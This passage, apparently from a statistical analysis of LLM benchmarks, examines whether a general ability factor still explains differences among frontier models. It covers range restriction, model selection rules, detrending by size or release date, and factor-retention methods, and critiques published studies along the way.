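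It is also unclear which models "all models" would include. Medical schools have a list of applicants, and *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* uses the applicants' variances and covariances in Lawley's version of the correction. No such list exists for AI, so the analyst has to choose the comparison group and can raise the corrected correlation by widening it. Ilić's leaderboard included models with 1 million parameters, and leaving them out would reduce the spread of ability and therefore the corrected correlation.

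Comparing uncorrected correlations can also mislead, however. Dunbar and Linn described a case in which two predictors had correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 with job performance among all applicants. If an employer hires only the top 10% on the better predictor, the correlations among those hired fall to 0.23 and 0.31, so the better predictor now looks worse. Similarly, if people choose the "leading" models by their rank on an index, the index will look like a poorer predictor of agentic performance than a benchmark that had less influence on the selection. The index may in fact be the poorer predictor among those models, but this doesn't mean that it measures ability badly.

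### What would show that the structure has changed

The theory is more useful for identifying quantities that a narrow range should not change. The most direct test compares unstandardized loadings. If one unit of general ability corresponds to 17.9 points on every benchmark among weaker models, but to 17.9 points on exams and only 9 on agentic tests among the leaders, then the relationship between general and agentic ability differs between the two groups.

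The standard way to test this is to fit a factor model to both groups at once, first with separate loadings for each group and then with the same loadings for both. Equal loadings nearly always fit somewhat worse, so the test is whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) gives two criteria. The first is a likelihood ratio test, based on the increase in chi-square, a measure of misfit. With twelve benchmarks and one factor, equal loadings impose 11 constraints, so an increase of more than 19.7 would be significant at the 5% level. Under the second criterion, a drop of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index, a score for overall fit, is evidence against equal loadings.

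This test can detect changes in some loadings relative to others, but not a proportional change in all of them. If every loading halves and the spread of ability stays the same, the covariances are identical to those from unchanged loadings and half the spread. To rule out a general decline in loadings, the analyst needs a measure of general ability from outside the benchmarks in the analysis, or at least one benchmark whose loading is known not to have changed.

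Meredith requires that the factor also explain the gaps between the groups' average scores. If the leaders outscore the weaker models by 30 points on exams, and agentic tests have the same loading, the gap on agentic tests should also be 30 points. A gap of 45 would mean that the leaders as a group had improved at agentic work beyond their gain in general ability, but it would not show how they differ among themselves.

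The specific variances can also rise while the loadings stay equal, such as when developers specialize. Meredith distinguishes strong invariance, where the loadings are equal and the factor explains the gaps in averages, from strict invariance, where the specific variances are equal as well. In his example with twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, forcing equal specific variances raised chi-square by 8.04 for two constraints. If the variances were actually equal, an increase at least that large would happen about 2% of the time.

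When Meredith combined the women and men in that example and ignored sex, a fourth factor appeared that made sense only as a difference between the sexes. Pooling models from before and after a change in training methods could likewise create an extra factor that describes the difference between the two generations. That factor might have nothing to do with what separates models within either generation.

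Correlation between the specific parts of tests is a further sign that the leading models' abilities are organized differently from those of weaker models, but only if that correlation is weaker or absent in the wider sample. Suppose that, in the original example, half of the specific variance on agentic tests is common to all of them. In the wide sample, agentic tests then correlate at 0.90 with one another and at 0.80 with other tests, a difference that is easy to miss. At u = 0.3, the correlations are 0.63 and 0.26, so a strong agentic factor seems to have appeared, although only the range has changed. Finding an agentic factor among the leaders would therefore show that one number is not enough to describe them, but would not by itself show that their abilities are organized differently.

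Ten leading models are too few to fit twelve separate loadings with any confidence. A simpler check is to plot each benchmark against an outside measure of general ability and compare the slopes for weaker and stronger models. Detterman, Thompson and Plomin (1990) note in *Differences in Heritability Across Groups Differing in Ability* that slopes are not subject to restriction of range. But selecting models on the benchmark itself flattens the slope, and so does noise in the measure of general ability, which flattens it more when the real differences are small.

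### The precedent from human intelligence

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether this kind of change happens in people. Spearman proposed in 1927 that the more general ability a person has, the less a further increase helps. He expected tests to correlate less among abler people, a prediction now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If the law is right, general ability explains less of abler people's test performance even after allowing for a narrow range, and *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* adds that the variance general ability leaves unexplained should be larger in this group.

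The idea attracted little attention until 1989, when Detterman and Daniel examined the data used to set the norms for two widely used intelligence tests. They divided people into five groups by IQ. The average correlation between subtests fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest and was more than twice as large in low-IQ groups as in high-IQ groups. Detterman and colleagues report that the pattern held with and without a correction for restricted range. They found a similar decline in 140 pairs of twins, except in the lowest group, which was very small.

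Later evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns is mostly favourable but uneven. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that correlations and loadings decrease with ability. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested about 800 to 4,000 British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component explained more variance in the less able half at every age, but most of the differences were not significant.

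One objection is that ordinary tests are too easy for able people. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, compare this to ranking weightlifters with moderate weights. They gave 25 high-ability and 20 low-ability boys tests that included doing two tasks at once, such as finding hidden figures while listening for a changed note. Scores on these harder tests had more in common in the high-ability group, the opposite of what the law predicts. In a second study, using perceptual speed tests that were easy for everyone, the correlations were the same in both groups. These samples are too small to settle much about people, but the objection applies directly to AI, because a benchmark on which every leading model scores 97% can't show whether different abilities are correlated among those models.

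The shape of the score distribution matters too. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, simulated data in which the law was false and found that modest positive skew, with most scores low and a long tail of high ones, was enough to make it appear true under the traditional methods. Negative skew, which a ceiling tends to produce, made the reverse of the law appear true. So a ceiling does not always weaken correlations at the top, and its effect depends on the tests and method used.

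Selection can also create the appearance of Spearman's law of diminishing returns (SLODR). In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) simulated 17,000 people with no diminishing returns and removed those with the highest general ability. This left 12,218 people whose scores bunched toward the top. They then rescaled the scores to follow a bell curve, a routine step in psychology. The result looked almost exactly like data simulated with the law built in, because rescaling had stretched the crowded upper end and enlarged the specific differences among the most able people who remained.

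Researchers who study AI models rescale scores in a similar way. The logarithmic conversion in BenchPress makes a one-point gap at 95% count about five times as much as the same gap at 50%. This is reasonable if scores follow an S-shaped curve, because a one-point gain near the top then reflects a larger gain in ability. However, the conversion also magnifies specific strengths and errors in scores near the top. A claim that leading models have become more uneven should therefore hold for both the raw percentages and the converted scores, or include an argument for why one scale is right.

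## Choosing a set of comparable frontier models

The spread ratio u depends on which models a researcher compares. "Similar scale" can mean similar training compute, parameter count, release date, price or score on a composite index. These definitions select different models. Selecting models with similar composite scores can make benchmarks correlate negatively, because a model that scores higher on one benchmark has to score lower on others to keep the same composite score.

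### Five definitions of similar scale

Training compute is the obvious measure of scale, since ability rises with it within a model family. But developers of closed models rarely disclose it. Epoch AI lists no figure for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and marks its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. The available estimates are also a poor guide to ability across developers. Training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Despite this fiftyfold range, all three models score between 147 and 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Grok 4 scores lowest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out nine months after Grok 4, so better training methods probably explain some of this mismatch.

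Matching models closely on compute doesn't equalize their ability either. In the same data, six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) from the second half of 2025 have estimated compute of 4.2 to 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Their index scores range from 140.6 to 146.6, a wider spread than among the ten best models in September 2026.

Parameter count has the same disclosure problem. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI has not revealed the parameter count of GPT-6 Astra. The count is also ambiguous for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. One Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active.

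Among open models, larger models tend to have higher general ability. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard and separated a general factor from six factors specific to single benchmarks. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase of 1.05 units in the general factor and 0.52 in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, the knowledge exam. The other five barely changed. Matching models on size would therefore remove much of the variation in general ability and leave most of the specific differences. This is useful for the question here, but it is only possible with open models.

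Selecting models by release window requires only public information, but models released in the same window can differ in capability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 index points, or four months. A three-month window can therefore include models separated by much more than three months of progress.

Price depends on profit margins and competition as well as on the model. Anthropic charges less for Claude Fable 5.2 than it did for the weaker Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. A fixed price band therefore soon fills with stronger models.

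The price per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) is also a poor guide to the cost of a task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, against a median of $10, and 275 million tokens used to complete the index, against a median of 72.8 million. The output alone would cost $11,000, about 15 times the $728 for a model at both medians.

The last option is to choose models whose scores on a composite index fall within a set band, which matches them directly on estimated ability. Which models count as comparable then depends on the index. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on Artificial Analysis' general index in September, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a 99% probability that Astra is the more capable of the two, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The probability that Astra is more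 capable than Claude Opus 5.5 is only 72%. Epoch AI can calculate these probabilities because it now uses the method described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version's results depend on how it handles perfect scores.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

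"Scale" once referred mainly to the compute used to train a model to predict text. Developers now use a growing amount of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Two models with equal total compute can therefore have different strengths, because their developers can divide it differently between text prediction and reinforcement learning, and can train them on different tasks during reinforcement learning.

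The change has probably been large. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 index points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 per year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI notes only that the speed-up roughly coincides with reasoning models and the greater use of reinforcement learning, which does not establish the cause.

Inference compute, the computation a model does while answering, also makes models harder to compare because users can change it. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort and 43 at low effort. Both settings use the same parameters, so neither training compute nor parameter count can explain the 14-point difference.

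A comparison therefore has to fix the effort setting as well as the model. Running every model at its highest setting shows what each can do, but some will use several times as much computation as others. Giving every model the same budget per task shows which performs best for that budget, and may rank them differently.

### How narrow the range is

In the paper that the Epoch index is based on, Ho and colleagues put the ten best models in their data within about 0.2 capability units of one another, and Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 1.25 units apart. The ratio of these two ranges gives a first estimate of u of about 0.2/1.25 = 0.16.

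A ratio of ranges equals a ratio of standard deviations only if the models are spread in the same way over both ranges. The 17 notable models that Ho and colleagues list scores for have a standard deviation of 0.37. Ten models spaced evenly over 0.2 units would have a standard deviation of 0.067, so the ratio of standard deviations, u, would be 0.18. Both figures describe late 2025.

The Epoch AI data of 1 September 2026 include an interval for nearly every model. The ten highest scores were:

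162.5, 161.7, 161.6, 161.1, 158.9, 158.7, 158.6, 157.7, 157.3, 157.1

Their mean is 159.5. The squared deviations from it sum to 36.1, and dividing by 9 gives a variance of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 points. One option for the wide sample is the 23 models that set a record on release, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Their scores range from 126.2 to 162.5 and have a standard deviation of 11.8, so u = 2.0/11.8 = 0.17, almost the same as a year earlier.

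Some of the spread among the ten models is estimation error. A 90% interval is about 3.29 standard errors wide, so the interval for Claude Fable 5, from 159.3 to 165.8, implies a standard error of about 2.0. The average error variance across the ten is 2.6. If the errors were independent, the true variance would be 4.0 − 2.6 = 1.4, the true standard deviation would be 1.2, and u would be about 0.10. But the models share many benchmarks, and an error that moves all their scores together does not affect the gaps between them. The true value of u is therefore probably between 0.10 and 0.17.

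The choice of wide sample matters even more. The full set of about 230 models includes many small ones from 2023 and has a standard deviation of 21, which lowers u for the top ten to 0.09. Anyone using u to predict how far a published loading should fall needs to calculate it with the standard deviation of the sample that produced the loading.

The table applies the same calculation to other ways of choosing models from the September data.

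| Set of models | Models | Developers | Standard deviation | u, against 23 record-setters | u, against all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released since 1 June 2026 | 24 | 12 | 5.0 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Best of these from each developer | 12 | 12 | 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Of those twelve, within 8 points of the leader | 8 | 8 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ten highest scores | 10 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

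The definition of "similar" can therefore decide the result of a factor analysis. If two benchmarks each have a squared loading of 0.8 among the record-setters, then by the attenuation formula they should correlate at 0.42 among the 24 recent releases but only at 0.10 among the top ten. A researcher who studied the 24 releases would report a moderate general factor, while one who studied the top ten would report almost none, even if the structure of ability were identical in both sets.

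The range at the top also changes with each release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. Bogaart and colleagues report that in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169. These three scores have a standard deviation of 4.0, twice that of the September top ten. Three models are too few to estimate u, and the October score predates the change of method, but the jump shows that one release can widen the range considerably. Scores from different dates are also not strictly comparable. Astra, for example, scored 166 in an earlier edition of the index.

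### Why equal totals make models look like specialists

If the benchmarks under study also make up the index, choosing models with equal index totals lowers the correlations between those benchmarks. This is a more serious defect of an index band than its dependence on the index.

Suppose that each model has K benchmark scores, standardized within the selected group so that each has a variance of 1. The variance of their sum is the K variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. For standardized scores a covariance is a correlation, so if r̄ is the mean correlation,

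variance of the sum = K + K(K − 1)r̄

If every selected model has the same total, the sum does not vary and the left side is zero. Solving for r̄ gives

r̄ = −1/(K − 1)

The result follows from the equal totals and is not evidence of how developers trained the models. With three benchmarks, the mean correlation must be −0.5, which is why the invented models D, E and F had that value. With twelve, it must be −0.09. If scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others, these values no longer apply, but the covariances must still add up to a negative number.

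The effect is clearest with two tests. Suppose nine models have every combination of 60, 70 and 80 points on a knowledge exam and an agentic test. The correlation between the tests is zero, because a model's knowledge score does not help predict its agentic score. Selecting only the models that average 70 leaves three, with scores of 60 and 80, 70 and 70, and 80 and 60, and the correlation among them is −1. An observer who saw only these three might conclude that developers must sacrifice knowledge to gain agentic skill, but the full set contains a model with 80 on both.

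Real bands allow some variation in the total, which weakens the effect without removing it. If v is the variance of a model's average standardized score within the group, the same equation becomes

r̄ = (Kv − 1)/(K − 1)

The mean correlation is negative whenever v is less than 1/K. With twelve benchmarks, that means the average has a standard deviation below 0.29. A researcher who selects models within a narrow band on the average of the scores under study is setting the mean correlation, and shouldn't present it as a finding. A mean of −1/(K − 1) isn't evidence of a real trade-off either, because it is the lowest value possible. Only the pattern of individual correlations could provide that evidence, for example if agentic tests correlated positively with one another and strongly negatively with exams.

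GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have similar general scores but different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 on the general index, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Fable 5.1 has 164 on the general index and 167 for software engineering. Epoch AI explains that the benchmarks behind the mathematics and software scores are a subset of those in the general index. A model that scores above its general score in mathematics must therefore score below it on some other benchmarks. The gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores is thus not evidence that OpenAI gave up software skill to gain mathematical skill.

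An index band around the leaders can also exclude specialized models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may receive a low index score despite being very capable in its own domain. The sample would then lose the clearest examples of the specialization the researcher is looking for.

The arithmetic does not apply when the index contains none of the benchmarks under study. Selecting models on a separate measure of general ability lowers the correlations between benchmarks toward zero but not below it, as long as the part of each score specific to its benchmark is unrelated to that measure.

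### Models that are not separate cases

Near-copies of a model are not independent cases, so Ilić and Gignac removed them from their sample. Data on frontier models also contain near-copies, most clearly when one model appears at several effort settings. Claude Opus 4.6 appears five times in Epoch AI's data, from no thinking to maximum effort, with the same index score each time. One model can also appear under different names. Anthropic states that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share an underlying model and that Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

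Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on another's outputs, so the smaller model may inherit the original's strengths and weaknesses. Releases from one developer can also share training data, methods and priorities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They call this weak evidence of specialization. If developers' models do specialize in this way, three Claude models provide much the same evidence about how coding relates to work with images.

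Hardy and colleagues measured how much such groupings matter on a large leaderboard. Many of its entries are fine-tunes (copies with further training), merges (combinations of several models) or quantizations (copies stored at lower precision) of a few original models. The researchers classified each entry by architecture, type of deployment and contributor (mainly who submitted it). They estimated that contributor accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, architecture for 4% and deployment for 2%.

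The 9% from contributors is a share of a total that includes 43% from some benchmarks being harder than others. That difference is the same for every model and can't change a ranking, although the paper describes the total as rank-relevant variance. Without it, the contributor share is 0.086/(1 − 0.431), or 15%. Another 4% of the original total comes from contributors doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, which is the part that resembles specialization.

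These figures do not carry over directly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most contributors to that leaderboard adapt open models made by others, and Hardy and colleagues caution that the category also reflects unrecorded differences in training and documentation. Their result for the top of the ranking may be more relevant. When they re-ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for contributor and deployment, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.86. Yet 64% of the models in the bottom 1% stayed there and only one model in the top 1% did, so small adjustments can reorder models that are close together.

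Among the ten leaders of September 2026, five came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and one each from Google DeepMind and Moonshot. A standard formula for clustered samples gives a rough idea of how much information they contain. On average, each of the ten shares its developer with 2.6 others. If models from one developer correlate at ρ in the quantity of interest, the effective number of models is

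10 / (1 + 2.6ρ)

The effective sample size is 6.6 at ρ = 0.2 and 4.3 at ρ = 0.5. The formula is exact for an average and only approximate for a correlation, but in both cases the effective sample is smaller than the number of models.

### A selection rule and its costs

Release date is the best starting point, because it is public and does not select on scores. The following rule adds a rough match on ability while avoiding the problem of equal totals:

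1. Fix a date and list the general-purpose models released in the previous three months.
2. Keep one flagship per developer. Choose it by how the developer presents its models, before looking at any benchmark results, and drop models known to be distilled from another on the list.
3. Run each model at its highest generally available effort and record the tokens and cost. For agentic benchmarks, use the same scaffold throughout.
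4. Calculate an index from benchmarks outside the study, and drop models more than 8 points below the leader. This is a little over half a year of progress at 14 points per year.
5. Report the number of developers and the spread ratio, and repeat the analysis with a different window and a different cutoff.

On the September data, the first step leaves 24 models, the second 12 and the fourth 8. These counts assume that each developer's flagship is its model with the highest index score, and they use the published index instead of a separate one, so a real study would get a slightly different list.

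Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If two benchmarks had an observed correlation of zero across the eight, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.71 to 0.71, which is compatible with anything from a strong general factor to a strong trade-off. Relaxing the cutoff adds four models but doubles the standard deviation, and lengthening the window brings back the trend of progress over time.

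The rule also excludes models that a buyer might want to compare. Three of the four highest scorers in September came from OpenAI or Anthropic within the three-month window, but the rule would keep only one per developer. Gemini 3.7 Flash would represent Google, whose latest Pro model dated from February. The cutoff can still remove a specialist, as any floor on general ability can. Adding cohorts from earlier dates would increase the number of models, but successive releases from the same developer are not independent, and the analyst would have to remove differences in average ability between cohorts.

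## Removing scale and release date, then counting factors

An analyst who wants more than eight or twelve models can keep the whole sample and subtract the part of each score that scale or release date predicts. Studies that do this still find a large general factor. But the adjusted scores still span a much wider range of ability than exists among frontier models, so the factor may explain little of the difference between frontier models.

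### How to remove a trend

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each benchmark, fit a line or curve that predicts a model's score from its release date or from the logarithm of its size.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one. A model that scores 66% where the curve predicts 60% has a leftover of +6 points.
3. Correlate the leftovers of each pair of benchmarks across the models.
4. Factor-analyze those correlations and count the factors.

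If the trend is a straight line, step 3 gives what statisticians call a partial correlation:

leftover correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₜr₂ₜ) / √((1 − r₁ₜ²)(1 − r₂ₜ²))

Here r₁₂ is the original correlation between the two benchmarks, and r₁ₜ and r₂ₜ are their correlations with release date. If the benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with date, the correlation after removing date is (0.80 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.61.

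A positive value means that models that score higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the other. A general factor in the residuals is therefore a tendency to score above or below expectation on all benchmarks. A second factor might be a tendency to score above expectation specifically on agentic work.

The subtraction also removes real progress. Newer models know more and reason better, and Zhu, who adjusts leaderboard scores for release date, points out that the trend includes this improvement. If the general factor shrinks after the adjustment, the missing part is what release date could predict, which is not necessarily an artifact.

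Removing a trend has the same effect as narrowing the range. Suppose one factor underlies all the scores, release date predicts a share q of the variance in general ability, and the specific parts of the scores are unrelated to date. Removing the date trend then leaves 1 − q of that variance, so the spread ratio u is √(1 − q). If date predicts half the variance, u is 0.71. For the ten leading models of September 2026, u was between 0.10 and 0.17. Date would have to predict at least 97% of the variance in general ability to narrow a sample that much.

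An imperfect adjustment can also create a factor. Scores flatten as they approach 100%, so a straight line through scores by release date fits an old benchmark badly. The oldest and newest models fall below the line and those in between lie above it. If several benchmarks flatten at about the same time, their residuals correlate for this reason alone. Parameter count causes a similar problem because it is only a rough measure of scale. Two models of equal size may have trained on very different amounts of text, and this difference stays in the residuals of every benchmark.

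### Removing model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed size from the scores of 4,395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores cover 19 multiple-choice tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that runs from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. For each test he fitted the curve

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log N − β)))

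N is the number of parameters, and c is the score expected from random guessing. A model with log N = β scores halfway between c and 100%, and α controls how steeply scores rise around that point. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the test.

Subtracting these curves lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. If all the tests correlated equally, the first component's share of the variance would fall from 66% to 51%. One unchanged general factor would produce this drop in correlation if size predicted about 48% of the variance in general ability. In Kearns's factor analysis of the raw scores, size predicts 47% of the variance in the dominant factor, almost exactly that amount. So the lower correlations are what a narrower range would produce, and more than half of the variance in the general factor is unrelated to parameter count.

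Kearns nevertheless concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for size and that a latent general ability is illusory. He bases this on comparing five-factor models that differ in whether they use raw percentages or a logarithmic conversion of the scores, and in whether size helps predict the factors.

| Scores | Size included | Shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw percentages | No | 72%, then 16% |
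| Converted | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Converted | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

His main comparison is between the first row, which has one dominant factor, and the last row, which has two large factors and a smaller one. But the middle row has almost the same split, and it uses no information about size. Converting the scores broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing.

The split is also weak evidence against general ability. Kearns allows the three factors to correlate, so general ability can be present as a correlation among them rather than as a separate factor. All three rise with model size, each starting at a larger size than the one before, which suggests that they may sort the tests partly by difficulty. Including size did improve the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, from 222,703 to 219,439 (lower is better). Size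 therefore helps predict the scores, but it would also do so if it were one cause of general ability.

The large sample makes these correlations look more certain than they are, because Kearns, unlike Ilić and Gignac, did not remove near-copies.

Models' scores still differ widely after the effects of training compute and release date are removed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, predicted the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models from compute, release period and developer. Depending on the sample, the developer accounted for 14–34% of the variation, and 32–47% remained as differences between individual models. One benchmark can't show whether these differences are general. A developer's better training methods will appear as a general factor in the remaining differences if they raise every score, but as variation specific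 to knowledge tests if they raise only knowledge scores.

### Removing release date

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores are missing. The main results come from 19 models with scores on all five of these non-agentic tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond.

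The first component explains 90% of the variance in the raw scores. Release date explains between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in individual test scores. After Krakauer subtracts a straight-line release-date trend from each test, all ten correlations between tests are still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component explains 77% of the remaining variance. With 22 models and four tests, removing the trend lowers the first component's share from 93% to 81%.

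A single unchanged factor could also produce this decline. A share of 90% on five equally correlated tests corresponds to an average correlation of 0.875. For the average to fall from 0.875 to 0.71, date would have to predict 65% of the variance in general ability and therefore 57% of the variance on each test, which is within the observed range. Krakauer compares the 0.71 with a raw average of 0.82, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight benchmarks.

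The 77% figure still comes from models of very unequal strength. Krakauer rescales the general factor so that the weakest of the 19 models scores 0 and the strongest 100. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 58, while Llama 2 70B Chat, released four months later, scores 0. Removing the date trend slightly widens the gap between them.

### Whether the factor is splintering

Krakauer bases the claim that the general factor has splintered since early 2024 on separate analyses of each period, using four tests (the five above without GPQA Diamond). The analyses use eigenvalues, which are the variances of the components. Each standardized test has a variance of 1, so the four eigenvalues add up to 4.

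| Period | Models | Average correlation | First-component share | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The published figures for the last period are impossible. A share of 64% means that the first eigenvalue is 2.56, and 2.56 + 1.88 = 4.44, which is more than the total of 4 for all the eigenvalues. A mismatch in the calculation almost certainly caused the error. If the analyst divides by n when standardizing the scores and by n − 1 when calculating the correlations, every eigenvalue is too large by a factor of n/(n − 1).

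With four models, that factor is 4/3, and dividing 1.88 by it gives 1.41. The first two eigenvalues then add up to 3.97, which is possible. The same correction turns 0.28 and 0.49 into 0.24 and 0.42, the values in Krakauer's appendix. The shares are ratios, so the error does not affect them.

Even after this correction, four models are too few to show that the factor weakened. They can differ in at most three independent directions, so only three eigenvalues are above zero. These average 1.33, so a second eigenvalue above 1 is unremarkable. Four unrelated tests would give a first-component share of roughly 60% on average, close to the observed 64%. For a correlation of 0.43 among four models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.91 to 0.98. The last row is compatible both with no general factor and with one as strong as in 2023.

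The earlier decline is based on more data. With GPQA Diamond included, the first-component share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer argues that a time trend can't explain this because models within a period came out only months apart. But the second period lasts 13 months, and MATH scores rose by 34 points a year over the whole sample, or 37 points in 13 months. The second period also includes both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. If the spread of general ability in the third period was 55% of that in the second, one unchanged factor would produce the whole decline. Chance could also explain it. The two shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72, and for a single pair of tests, a difference of that size between two samples of seven is far from significant.

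Adding the models one at a time in order of release gives much steadier results. On four tests, the first-component share peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. Krakauer reports a significant change point in this series (p = 0.004) but acknowledges that neighbouring values share all but one of their models. This overlap makes the series drift smoothly even when nothing changes. Because the change-point test compares the series with randomly shuffled values, it will produce too many false positives.

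Krakauer also reports that the first component rotates, meaning the tests' weights change, and links this to models handing procedural work to tools. The largest rotation, when DeepSeek V3 entered the five-test sample, was a small one of 6.4 degrees, with a cosine similarity of 0.994 between the old and new weights. Dropping DeepSeek V3 from the full sample rotates the component by 5.6 degrees, and dropping GPT-4 rotates it by 3.4, so the effect depends heavily on single models. The benchmarks were designed for models working without tools, so they provide no direct evidence about tool use.

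### Negative correlations that the method creates

In another analysis, Krakauer subtracts the first component instead of the date trend. Seven of the ten correlations among the five tests then become negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as trade-offs beneath the general factor, such as between knowledge and coding.

An average correlation close to −0.24 was nearly inevitable because the five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, from 0.44 to 0.46. Subtracting that component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average, so each model's residuals add up to about zero. The average correlation must then be close to −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, as it is for models chosen to have equal totals.

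Residual scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and those on GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Since the average correlation across all ten pairs is nearly fixed, the other eight must average about −0.44 to offset these two. Their strong negative values are therefore not separate evidence of trade-offs.

However, the same two pairs stand out when Krakauer removes only the date trend, a step that does not force any correlation to be negative. The correlations within the pairs are then 0.86 and 0.90, compared with only 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. This is the paper's best evidence for group factors, but it comes from 19 models of widely differing ability, so it doesn't show that such factors have become stronger among the leading models.

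### Two rules for counting factors

The simplest rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above one, because a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single test. In a small sample, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above one even if the tests have nothing in common. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that the rule therefore regularly keeps too many factors.

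Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold of one with a threshold that depends on the size of the sample:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix.
2. Shuffle each test's scores among the models, separately for each test. This preserves the distribution of scores on every test but destroys any relationship between tests.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling many times.
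4. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the largest shuffled eigenvalues. Then compare the second with the second-largest shuffled eigenvalues, and stop at the first failure.

Krakauer shuffled the data 10,000 times. The table gives the results for five of his samples, with the thresholds in brackets.

| Models | Tests | Largest eigenvalue (threshold) | Second eigenvalue (threshold) |
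|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4 | 3.73 (1.81) | 0.16 (1.30) |
| 19 | 5 | 4.50 (2.06) | 0.35 (1.48) |
| 9 | 6 | 3.73 (2.91) | 1.49 (1.92) |
| 8 | 4 | 3.66 (2.44) | 0.24 (1.48) |
| 7 | 4 | 3.21 (2.56) | 0.42 (1.51) |

Parallel analysis keeps exactly one factor in every row. For the nine models, the eigenvalue-above-one rule would also keep the second factor, which has an eigenvalue of 1.49, but 65% of the shuffles produced a larger one. With the seven models in the last row, the largest eigenvalue must exceed 2.56 to count as evidence of even one factor. The four models released from September 2024 had a largest eigenvalue of 2.56, which is not enough, because the threshold would be higher for so few models.

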